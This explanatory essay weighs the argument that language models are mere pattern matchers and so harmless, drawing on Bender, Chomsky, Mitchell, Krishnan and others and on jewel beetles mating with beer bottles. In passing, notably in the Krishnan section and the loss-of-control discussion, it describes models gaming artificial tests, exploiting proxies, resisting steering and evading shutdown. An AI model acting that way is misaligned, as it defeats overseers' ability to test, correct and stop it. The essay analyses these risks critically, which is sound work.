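# The argument that AI is only pattern matching and so cannot be dangerous, and what the jewel beetle shows about it

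## What the argument says and what "pattern matching" can mean

Sceptics use the pattern-matching argument to dismiss warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could do grave harm. The argument is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. Sceptics say these programs only fit statistical patterns in that writing, and that the resulting imitation of intelligence is no serious danger. One reply is that evolved creatures also rely on crude cues. Male jewel beetles, for example, try to mate with beer bottles. Researchers who work on AI risk add that a system can be good at a task, and hard for people to control, without understanding anything.

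### The argument in steps

Few writers set the argument out in full. As premises and a conclusion it runs like this:

1. Language models only fit statistical patterns in their training data. (A claim of fact.)
2. Fitting patterns is not understanding, so the models understand nothing. (An inference, which depends on what "understanding" means.)
3. A system that understands nothing lacks the capability to do serious damage. (An inference from a missing mental quality to a limit on performance.)
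4. A system that understands nothing has no will of its own, so it will not resist people who try to correct or stop it. (An inference from the same missing quality to a limit on behaviour.)
5. Therefore language models pose no serious risk. (The conclusion.)

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three other sceptical arguments from the popular press in this way, and cautioned that a reconstruction need not match what any one writer believes. This also applies here. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) comes close to making the complete argument, while Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, relies on the absence of beliefs and intentions. China Daily (2026) was still publishing the core of the argument this January.

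The middle step of the argument depends on what "understanding" means. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. He credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but denies that they have the human kind. A sceptic who means experience can therefore defend the claim that models understand nothing, but must then explain why a program would need experiences to write a working computer virus. If the sceptic means functional understanding, a lack of it would limit what a system can do, but that lack has to be shown by testing because it does not follow from the fact that the system fits patterns.

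### What "predicts the next word" leaves out

Support for the factual premise usually comes from the way developers train these models. Training opens with next-token prediction, a token being a short piece of text about the length of a word. The online essay *Next token prediction is a misleading term* takes the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" as its example. Software cuts the sentence into pairs, such as "The cat" followed by "sat", and "The cat sat" followed by "on". The model receives the opening part of each pair and returns a probability for every token that could come next. For "The cat sat on the", the output might look like this (the figures are invented):

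| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| mat | 40% |
| floor | 20% |
| sofa | 15% |
| roof | 5% |
| all other words together | 20% |

The next word in the text is "mat", so the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make "mat" slightly more probable next time. The software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. For "mat" the penalty is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. If the next word had been "roof", the penalty would have been −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training reduces the average penalty, called the cross-entropy, over a vast body of text. When the finished model writes, the software typically draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

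This procedure does not specify how the model arrives at its probabilities. To continue "Nine plus nine makes" correctly, a model needs either a memory of the answer or some way of adding. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a comparison with human learners. Children learn to add partly because addition lets them predict what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a person doing a sum works through steps such as carrying the one, rather than guessing a teacher's next word. A description of the objective that shaped a skill therefore does not specify the steps used to perform it.

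Next-token prediction is also only the first stage of training. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper shows how a model behaves after that stage alone. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old and weak model trained only to predict the next token. GPT-2 continued the sentence instead of answering, with a made-up president who resigned under fire and won election to Congress in 1887. In ordinary text, a fragment like hers often leads into more prose of the same kind, which is what GPT-2 produced.

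Developers turn such a model into an assistant by post-training. They show it example instructions with suitable responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole response, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Human ratings mostly shape manners, helpfulness and refusals. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where they reward a right answer at the end of a long chain of working. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged predictor.

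One of Piper's readers objected that every such system is still a next-token predictor, that post-training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information comes from the first stage of training. The reader is right about the mechanism, since the output is still a list of probabilities for one token, but reinforcement learning changes what those probabilities mean. A 40% probability for "mat" now reflects how well responses containing "mat" have scored, rather than how often "mat" follows in human writing. How much of a model's ability comes from each stage is a harder question, and neither Piper nor her reader measures it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* does report an international panel's finding that techniques applied after initial training are driving recent progress.

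The slogan leaves out even more when developers build the model into an agent, a system that plans and uses tools to get things done. The model writes a command as text, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model then predicts what comes next, which may be another command. Lin notes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. His example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Piper got her own copy of GPT-2 in much this way. She asked Claude for a model of that type, and Claude installed one on her laptop within five minutes. "It only predicts the next word" is true of every step in that job, but a listener could infer almost nothing from it about whether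 the job would get done.

### Three senses of pattern matching

Pattern matching, broadly, means producing an output because the input resembles earlier examples. People use the phrase in at least three senses. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a forum essay from early in the debate, criticizes the labels "look-up table", "shallow pattern matcher" and "autocomplete" because each implies conclusions that nobody has argued for.

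In the narrowest sense, pattern matching is recalling stored examples. The system has seen this input, or one very like it, and returns what went with it before. A wider sense also includes surface rules, which apply to new inputs but depend on superficial features. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes the usual illustration, in which a model concludes that a glass knocked off a table may break merely because the words "glass" and "break" often occur together. Critics who say that a model is "merely" pattern matching commonly mean something like this, and infer that the model is not really reasoning.

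The widest sense covers any regularity learned from data, however abstract, such as grammar, the usual shape of a legal argument, or a method for solving equations. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the term this way in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most of the content words in a sports story with nonsense and asked a Gemini model to translate it. The model translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards", though it named the wrong teams. It had no stored copy of the story to recall, because ESPN had posted it that same day, and "plonges" has no familiar content words next to it. The structure of the passage and the numbers pointed to American football. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider this kind of pattern matching an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

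Three hypothetical programs that answer addition problems show how much the three senses differ. The problems are the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

One program is a table with all 10,000 answers in it. It is never wrong within its range, and it is pure recall.

Another uses a surface rule. It works out the answer's last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, then estimates the answer by rounding each number to its leading digit and adding. It picks the number closest to the estimate with that last digit, or the lower one if there is a tie. For 42 + 31, the estimate is 40 + 30 = 70 and the last digit is 3, so it picks 73, which is correct. For 46 + 37, the estimate is 50 + 40 = 90 and the last digit is again 3, so it picks 93, which is ten too high. Over the whole set, it is right about four times in five.

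The remaining program adds the digits column by column from the right, writes down the units of each column and carries any ten to the next. All three programs then get a pair of three-digit numbers to add.

| Program | 46 + 37 (correct: 83) | 347 + 285 (correct: 632) |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 10,000 sums | 83 | no entry |
| Last digit and rough size | 93 | 602 |
| Carrying | 83 | 632 |

The table has no entry for 347 + 285. If its builder makes it return the nearest entry, it gives 99 + 99 = 198. The surface rule still gives a plausible-looking answer, with the right last digit and about the right size. But rounding to the leading digit now discards far more, and the rule's success rate drops from about four in five to about one in ten for pairs of three-digit numbers. Carrying works as before: 7 + 5 is 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, so write 3 and carry 1; 3 + 2 + 1 is 6.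 It would work equally well on thirty-digit numbers.

Within the original range, the table and the carrying program both get all 10,000 answers right, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. A perfect score on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence about which kind of pattern matching produced it. A learner could also extract the carrying procedure from the 10,000 examples, which makes the procedure a learned regularity and so pattern matching in the widest sense. Learning systems can also move from one sense to another. *Against LLM Reductionism* describes a tiny network that at first memorised its sums and later found a general method. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) defines generalisation as using underlying patterns from training data to generate novel outputs, and cites research suggesting that memorising may even be a precondition for it.

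"Language models only fit patterns" is very plausible in the widest sense, and it is hard to see what could count against it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how models handle invented languages, argues that once patterns at every level of abstraction count, no one can maintain that a model never saw a comparable one. Even following an instruction is a pattern, and training text contains many examples of it. But nearly any learning system, including the carrying program, fits patterns in this sense, so the premise does not limit what a system can do. To conclude that AI is harmless, the sceptic has to mean that models only recall examples or apply surface rules, because a system that did only that would fail when conditions change. This narrower premise is substantial and could be false, and no description of the training objective can establish it. Researchers have to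 study how particular models handle new problems and what happens inside them.

### Which risks the argument would rule out

The conclusion is also vague, because "serious risk" covers several kinds of harm with different causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. It counts both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, but the pattern-matching argument applies to them so differently that they need separate names. Here, misuse means harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. An accident is harm from a system that fails at its task. Loss of control means that people can no longer predict, limit, correct or stop what a system does.

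The premise about will is irrelevant to misuse, because the person misusing the system supplies the will. The danger depends on whether the system can help that person, and even a system with narrow abilities may help a great deal. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Turning a list of candidate molecules into a weapon would take much more work. But the program needed no purposes of its own to produce the list, and the fact that it did not understand what the list was for should not reassure us.

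A model's lack of understanding can make accidents more likely, which counts against the argument. TechTalks mentions two lawyers who faced court sanctions over a brief, written by ChatGPT, that cited six cases the model had fabricated. It uses the example to show that a model can seem competent in law while knowing nothing about it. If so, the lack of understanding was part of what went wrong. The harm from such accidents depends on where the system is used, and they would not be harmless if a system that only fits surface rules were in charge of a hospital's drug orders. Lin argues more generally that treating language models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

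The sceptic's case is strongest against loss of control. In the scenario that dominates the literature, as Swoboda and colleagues describe it, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and resists attempts to shut it down or alter it. The scenario typically assumes a system at least as widely capable as a person, and a look-up table will not behave this way. Saba directs his version of the argument only at this scenario. He expressly sets aside the harm people do by misusing things such as knives or nuclear energy, so his argument gives no reason to worry less about misuse. TechTalks argues specifically against the risk of human extinction, and a great deal of harm falls short of that.

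Even to rule out loss of control, the argument needs a strong version of its premise about will, namely that only a system with something like desires would ever act to keep itself running or get around a restriction. Risk researchers deny this, holding that a trained tendency and sufficient skill would be enough.

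## The sceptics' case that imitation is not dangerous intelligence

The best-known arguments that language models understand nothing come from linguists and cognitive scientists, who rarely conclude from them that AI is safe. Writers who dismiss an AI catastrophe mostly have other reasons, such as AI's dependence on people for electricity and repairs. A sceptic who wants to argue that AI is safe because it understands nothing has to combine two bodies of work that had different purposes.

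### Words without a world

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, M ⊆ E × I. M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression such as "Open the window!" and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey, here that somebody should open a particular window. To understand e is to work out i. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn which intentions go with which expressions, however much text it gets.

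In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical regularities and in time can predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

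O can manage small talk, because such messages mainly serve a social purpose and need only be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build the thing. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. B's old replies don't help O here, and A would realise she wasn't talking to B if she survived. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 nearly the same plea, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

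GPT-2's reply is weak evidence about models seven years newer, but Bender and Koller's argument does not depend on it, because they claim an impossibility in principle. Their argument does assume that the system learns only from text. In their second example, a model has read all the well-formed Java programs on the website GitHub but has never seen one run. They say nobody could expect it to work out what a program would output. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to identify and interpret these tests would have a partial link to meaning. By the same reasoning, post-training that rewards a model when its programs run correctly also gives it more than text. So even on Bender and Koller's terms, it is unclear whether the octopus is a fair picture of a present-day assistant.

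They make another concession that matters more for risk. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched translations. If these became as accurate as systems that learn from matched translations, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their thesis, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. But anyone who accepts that alternative admits that a system can do skilled work without understanding it, and so can no longer infer that a system is weak because it does not understand.

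*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the thesis its slogan. "Stochastic" means involving chance. A stochastic parrot is a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning.

The paper that coined the phrase is about harm, though people often use the phrase to belittle AI. Readers automatically treat fluent text as if somebody meant it, and nobody is accountable for what a model writes. The paper describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. It also describes researchers who had GPT-3 write as a conspiracy theorist, and warns that extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text. In these cases the absence of meaning behind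 the words is part of the danger. Bender has kept to this kind of criticism. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (February 2026), she urged humanities scholars to speak out about AI's environmental impact and exploitative labour practices.

### Prediction without explanation

Other critics use "understanding" to mean causal knowledge. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, give the example of a falling apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They hold that intelligence requires knowing what could and could not be the case, and that machine learning only describes and predicts. When they call ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", they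 mean that it picks up correlations, which is close to the surface-rule sense of the term.

Their main evidence is about language. Chomsky's theory is that children are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages they can acquire. On this theory, a child could not naturally pick up a language that formed questions by reversing the order of all the words. Chomsky and colleagues claim that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and so cannot tell them apart. They also predict that such a program "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone. Both claims can be tested, but the essay reports no experiments.

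Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull fear that machine learning will "degrade our science and debase our ethics", despite what they think the programs lack. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars for human settlement. It summarized the arguments on both sides, declined to choose, and said that it had no moral beliefs. The three compare this to the banality of evil, the idea that people can do terrible things through thoughtless obedience. Sceptics who think AI is safe because it has no will draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation.

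### Skill that gives out without warning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, focuses on reliability. He told the New York Times in 2018 that language systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose", a remark Bender and Koller quote approvingly. Marcus considers unreliable AI dangerous because people will use it anyway, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on experiments with giant models.

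Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the fullest recent version of the case from reliability in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). "Jagged" means that success on one problem does not predict success on a similar one, though it usually would for a person. Mitchell grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in biology. But models still make mistakes when school word problems include irrelevant details, and they write confident summaries of books that do not exist.

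She also explains how good scores can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. A network from 2018 classified skin lesions accurately, in part because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. These are old systems, and they are better evidence of the weakness of tests than of what the newest models can do. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said last autumn that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

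Mitchell attributes the unevenness to how the models learn. People explore, intervene in the world and care about what happens to them, whereas a language model has no body and "no self-generated desires or motivations". This is very close to the pattern-matching argument's premise about will, but she uses it to explain the models' odd errors, not to conclude that they are safe. Her essay's subtitle mentions "dangerous unknowns". She is sympathetic to treating AI as a "normal" technology, like printing, but that still leaves society with a great deal to decide.

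The sceptic Hector Zenil of King's College London told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that he used to stand between those who call the models parrots and those who expect general intelligence from more data and more pattern matching. He now thinks the second camp "is more right than I believed". He still has doubts, because the models did badly when his team made the same type of problem slightly more complex. He infers that they patch together things they have seen. He partly credits systems that combine a language model with software for formal, rule-based reasoning for recent mathematical results. But he finds it "a little bit scary" that AI systems can now hack other systems, and he expects bad actors to take advantage.

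In a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, developers may find another method, and a system well short of human-level intelligence could still do serious harm. Mitchell also points out that ChatGPT and its competitors are "not simply language models" after all their extra training, so it is unclear which products the 2022 claim covers.

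### Who says the danger is small

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, argues more directly from the limits of AI's intelligence to a conclusion about its danger. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an extract from his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, he writes that there will be "no robo-apocalypse". He says smarter machines may change people's jobs but will not end human existence.

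He bases this on a distinction between two kinds of problem. In a path problem, the solver knows the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves, and can usually tell how close the goal is. An insight problem requires a new way of looking at the situation. Suppose a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and you want to know how many you must take out to be sure of a matching pair. Many educated people start calculating with the ratio, but the ratio is irrelevant, because any three socks in two colours include a pair. Most machine learning algorithms need a measure of progress, which suits them to path problems.

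Roitblat concludes that computers will lag behind people "for some time" at tasks that need creativity or common sense. A temporary lag cannot support a promise that machines will never end human existence. He also expects machines to outdo people wherever analysis is enough, and he gives no reason to think that all dangerous tasks require insight. It is also unclear whether the gap has lasted. Nautilus reports that an amateur mathematician used ChatGPT this year to solve a 60-year-old problem, and that the main logical breakthrough came from the model.

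Blair Fix goes further. In June 2023, on his blog Economics from the Top Down, he put the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero" as long as AI lacks a body that can sustain and copy itself. He argues that living things stay alive through a metabolism that evolution refined over billions of years, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that can do the same. ChatGPT runs on servers that people power and repair. If they stopped, he says, it would last a few seconds at best, so people could deal with a rogue program by switching it off.

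Fix says any tool that extends human abilities is dangerous, including AI, and points out that calculation combined with physics gave armies accurate artillery. His argument against extinction has little to do with pattern matching in any sense, because it would apply just as well to a machine that understood everything. It gives a good reason to doubt that today's AI could outlive humanity. But it does not show that a system could do only limited damage while people were still supplying it with power, and switching the system off only helps if somebody notices the problem in time.

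Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reached a more careful conclusion in the magazine Noema, also in 2023. They were responding to a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "an extremely unlikely scenario", but not an impossible one. They assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, and ask how it could wipe us out.

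They say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI does not compete with us for resources, because we supply its energy, chips and cables. It could kill on a huge scale only if people gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on what people build. To do without us, it would need fully automated mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. Each step would be slow and visible, a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Governments, they argue, should focus their limited attention on harms such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

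This argument is about priorities and does not require models to be stupid. Richards and colleagues say that current models arguably have "a form of intelligence and understanding of the world". They also warn that flawed, not very intelligent AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if someone built it into a nuclear strike system. Agüera y Arcas later co-wrote the 2026 paper that treats pattern matching, in the widest sense, as an ingredient of intelligence, so his doubts about extinction do not come from a low opinion of pattern matching.

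Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognize its dependence on humanity and therefore to protect us. A sceptic who says that AI understands nothing cannot use this part of their case, because the restraint depends on understanding. A system that merely followed surface rules could damage the people it relied on without recognizing that it did.

### Failing like a market

Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, accepts much of the sceptics' description of language models but expects the models to cause serious trouble. He distinguishes patterns from generators, the rules that produce the patterns. In the earlier addition example, carrying is a generator, while the table and the rounding rule reproduce many of the same results without carrying. When Krishnan says that models mostly learn patterns, he means shallower regularities like these two.

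Many different programs can produce the same output, so examples alone do not identify the right one. Krishnan hesitantly cites Gold's theorem, from learning theory. As he puts it, if a learner sees only positive examples and the class of possible programs is rich enough, no method can guarantee that it will settle on the true program. His title refers to the extra circles that astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition added to their model of the heavens, which improved the fit without revealing the law of gravity. He mentions a study in which models learned to predict the orbits of planets by approximating the paths, without finding the law behind them. In a footnote, he rightly adds that the study shows only that the models did not find the law under ordinary training, and that they may still be able to represent it.

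Krishnan still calls the models "indeed intelligent" and accepts that with enough data they sometimes find generators. Step-by-step reasoning helps too, because a model can explore several lines of thought, use tools and correct itself. But it learned its habits of reasoning from data as well, so the same difficulty applies to them.

Krishnan uses this account to explain behaviour that others find sinister. He expects capable models to detect artificial test scenarios and game them, because an excellent predictor notices when something looks odd. He also expects them to resist steering when they receive conflicting information, and to exploit proxies, the stand-ins designers use for what they really want. In his view, none of this requires the model to scheme. People who assume the model knew what was wanted will call this cheating, but he compares the model to water flowing downhill, towards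 a low point that shifts with the wording of the question.

He therefore thinks that the most likely AI disaster will resemble a flash crash, in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes, rather than Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. No program in a flash crash wants the market to fall. For the same reason, he expects alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, to resemble managing an economy, with many rules, strict supervision, constant data collection and an acceptance that things will still go wrong. He calls the comparison between AI and market intelligence speculative.

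Krishnan still sees a risk, but of a different kind. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a machine with evil intentions or to feel safe because there isn't one. Markets have no desires, yet governments struggle to control them. The comparison may understate the risk, since a stock exchange can suspend trading during a crash, while there may be no way to suspend AI systems spread across many companies. His remedy also has a weakness, because supervisors learn about a model partly by testing it, and he expects capable models to game the more contrived tests.

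### The argument at full strength

A sceptic can build a better argument from these materials than any one of the writers offers. It concedes that misuse and accidents are serious, and claims only that systems of the present kind are very unlikely to escape human control on a catastrophic scale:

1. The models' skills rest largely on surface rules, so they give out unpredictably when conditions differ from those in training.
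2. Escaping control would take a long series of actions in unfamiliar conditions, against people who were trying to stop it.
3. Over a long series, even rare errors add up to failure.
4. Throughout, the system would depend on people for power, hardware and repairs, which would give them time to step in.
5. A system with no desires of its own would have no reason to try again after a setback.

Some invented figures illustrate the third point. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the plan, it will complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. However, the calculation assumes that the system cannot notice a mistake and recover from it. A system that can do so even some of the time could succeed far more often.

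The dependence on people is real, but it helps only if those people recognize the danger and agree to act. The point about desires is weaker. Water keeps pressing against a dam without wanting anything, and on Krishnan's account a model could likewise keep pushing towards a result its training favoured.

But the argument depends most on one part of its opening premise, that an AI system becomes incapable in unfamiliar conditions. The octopus does, since it has nothing useful to say about the bear, and the models' mistakes in Mitchell's examples are also a kind of incapacity. These examples don't rule out a system that keeps its skills in new conditions and applies them to the wrong thing. Such a system might understand nothing, in any of the senses these critics mean, and it would be harder to control while remaining just as capable.

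## The jewel beetle and the reply that humans use shortcuts too

A male jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle is using his normal skills on the wrong object. He has flown over the scrub, picked out the bottle by sight, landed on it and begun to mate, as he would with a female. His mistake comes from a shortcut, a simple rule that relies on a cue instead of the thing that matters, and gives the right result in familiar conditions, where the two occur together. A common reply to the sceptic starts from the fact that people use shortcuts too. If human minds came from a blind process and still make crude errors, then a crude origin and crude errors cannot show that AI is harmless.

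### Beetles on bottles

Gwynne and Rentz described the behaviour in a two-page note, *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983). On 12 and 13 September 1981, the two entomologists were working on a different topic about 12 kilometres south-east of Dongara, Western Australia. They saw a male beetle trying to mate with a stubby, a squat brown beer bottle that holds about 370 millilitres. They looked around and found three more, two with males on them.

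They then placed four stubbies on open ground, where males flying overhead could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and the entomologists saw six males mount the bottles in all. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their remark that beetles on the bottles "did not leave unless displaced by us". One male held on while ants bit his exposed genitals. A dead male covered with ants lay about an inch from the same bottle, according to a passage that Crew quotes in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

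Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the beetles responded to the glass's shiny brown colour, which resembled a female's, and to small bumps around the base, which reflected light much as the dimples on her wing cases do. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize Winner*, a blog post about the note, adds that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, so glass alone was not enough. But wine bottles also differ from stubbies in size and shape, and the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

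Other sightings suggest that the males' rule is looser than "brown with bumps". *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell 2016) reports that in 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment. A park manager guessed that the material reflects light much as a female's wing cases do, and the rangers planned a study to test this. Scent may matter too. *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879* (Bellamy and Weir 2008) includes a colleague's remark that males fly to females that sit in foliage releasing pheromones. If he is right, sight is only part of how males find mates, and the usual summary of their rule (anything brown, shiny and dimpled) is a simplification.

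The same paper corrects the beetle's name. Gwynne and Rentz called it *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, and most retellings still do. An 1892 catalogue had merged a second species, *Julodimorpha saundersii*, into *bakewelli*, but Bellamy and Weir found no published reason for the merger and separated the two again. Their species account, reproduced in Plazi's *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, identifies the western species, *saundersii*, as the one on the bottles. It also mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel. The Australian Faunal Directory's entry, *Species Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1878*, accepts the change, although National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* said in 2021 that the designation was still debated.

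A more serious error concerns the beetles' fate. Donald Hoffman, the cognitive scientist who made them famous outside entomology, wrote in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2009) that the males' mistakes "nudged their species to the brink of extinction". In a 2015 talk, whose transcript DailyGood published, he added that Australia "had to change its bottles to save its beetles".

Hoffman's chapter gives no population figures to support the claim that the beetle nearly went extinct. Gwynne and Rentz had written only that discarded bottles "could potentially cause great interference with the mating system" of a species, and according to Scientific American's post, the effect on the population had not been studied. Samille Mitchell reported that people did not consider the bottles a threat to the species' survival, because vast areas of bush have no bottles in them. Individual males certainly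 died, but the reported harm does not amount to a near-extinction. Rentz said in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that bits of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles, and Gwynne thought that females were probably losing mates.

It is also doubtful that the brewery rescued the beetles by changing its bottles. Gwynne wrote to the brewery and got no answer. Later stubbies lacked the bumps, and a programme about insect behaviour said the brewery had changed them because of the research, but Gwynne could not verify this. The beetles are therefore evidence that a shortcut can lead an animal to persist in something useless and sometimes fatal, but not that a shortcut nearly destroyed a species.

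### Why a crude rule can pay

According to Hoffman, evolution left males with such poor judgement because they put little into each mating. A male loses little from a wasted attempt, but if he passes over a real female he loses a chance of offspring. Gwynne gave Live Science the same explanation, and said he had never heard of a female, who puts much more into reproduction, making this kind of error.

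A short calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the chance that an object that looks right is a female. Mounting it pays, on average, when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where the benefit is what a male gains from mating with a female and the cost is what he loses on anything else. The beetle does no arithmetic. Males whose behaviour happens to satisfy the inequality leave more offspring, and the behaviour spreads.

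Suppose a male gains 10 by finding a female and loses only 1 by making a mistake, because a male who lands on a dead leaf soon flies off. (All the figures here are invented.) In bush without bottles, 95% of the objects that look right are females, so he gains an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45 per attempt. Then people throw out so many bottles that only 10% of these objects are females. A male on a bottle also stays until ants attack him or the heat overcomes him, so he now loses 20 by making a mistake. He follows the same rule as before, but in these new surroundings his average falls to 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 20 = −17.

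| Chance that the object is a female | Cost of a mistake | Average result per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | +9.45 |
| 0.95 | 20 | +8.50 |
| 0.10 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 0.10 | 20 | −17.00 |

The middle rows show the effect of each change on its own. If bottles were common but males gave up quickly, the rule would still benefit males slightly. If males never gave up but bottles were rare, it would benefit them greatly. The rule is disastrous only when mistakes are frequent and males don't give up. In general, mounting benefits a male on average when p is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). This threshold is about 9% when the loss from a mistake is 1 and about 67% when it is 20.

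A careful male could inspect every object before mounting it. If the time and energy this took counted as a loss of 2, and inspection prevented all mistakes, he would average 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 in the old bush, less than his careless rivals. Among the bottles he would average −1, far better than the careless males' −17. But evolution would favour the careless males until the bottles arrived, and by then the population would contain few careful ones.

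Evolution also cannot favor one rule over another when both give the same results. Where there are no bottles, "mount females" and "mount anything brown, shiny and dimpled" pick out almost the same objects. Years of successful mating are therefore weak evidence that a male recognizes females, just as a perfect score on familiar sums did not show which program could add.

### Signals stronger than nature's

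The bottle may attract male beetles more strongly than a real female does. Hoffman calls it a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers a stronger instinctive response than the natural one. A herring gull chick pecks at a red spot near the tip of its parent's lower bill, and the parent brings up food. In the classic experiments on supernormal stimuli, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck offered chicks artificial bills and changed one feature at a time. The colour of the bill and head made little difference, but a bill that was longer and thinner than any real one, with a more conspicuous red spot, got more pecks than a normal bill.

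This result is hard to explain if the chick compares what it sees with a stored picture of a parent, because the artificial bill looks less like a parent's than an ordinary bill does. It makes sense if the chick's response increases with length, thinness and contrast. Among real gulls, such a rule needs no upper limit, because no parent has a bill long enough for a limit to matter. When the experimenters used bills beyond the natural range, the response kept rising.

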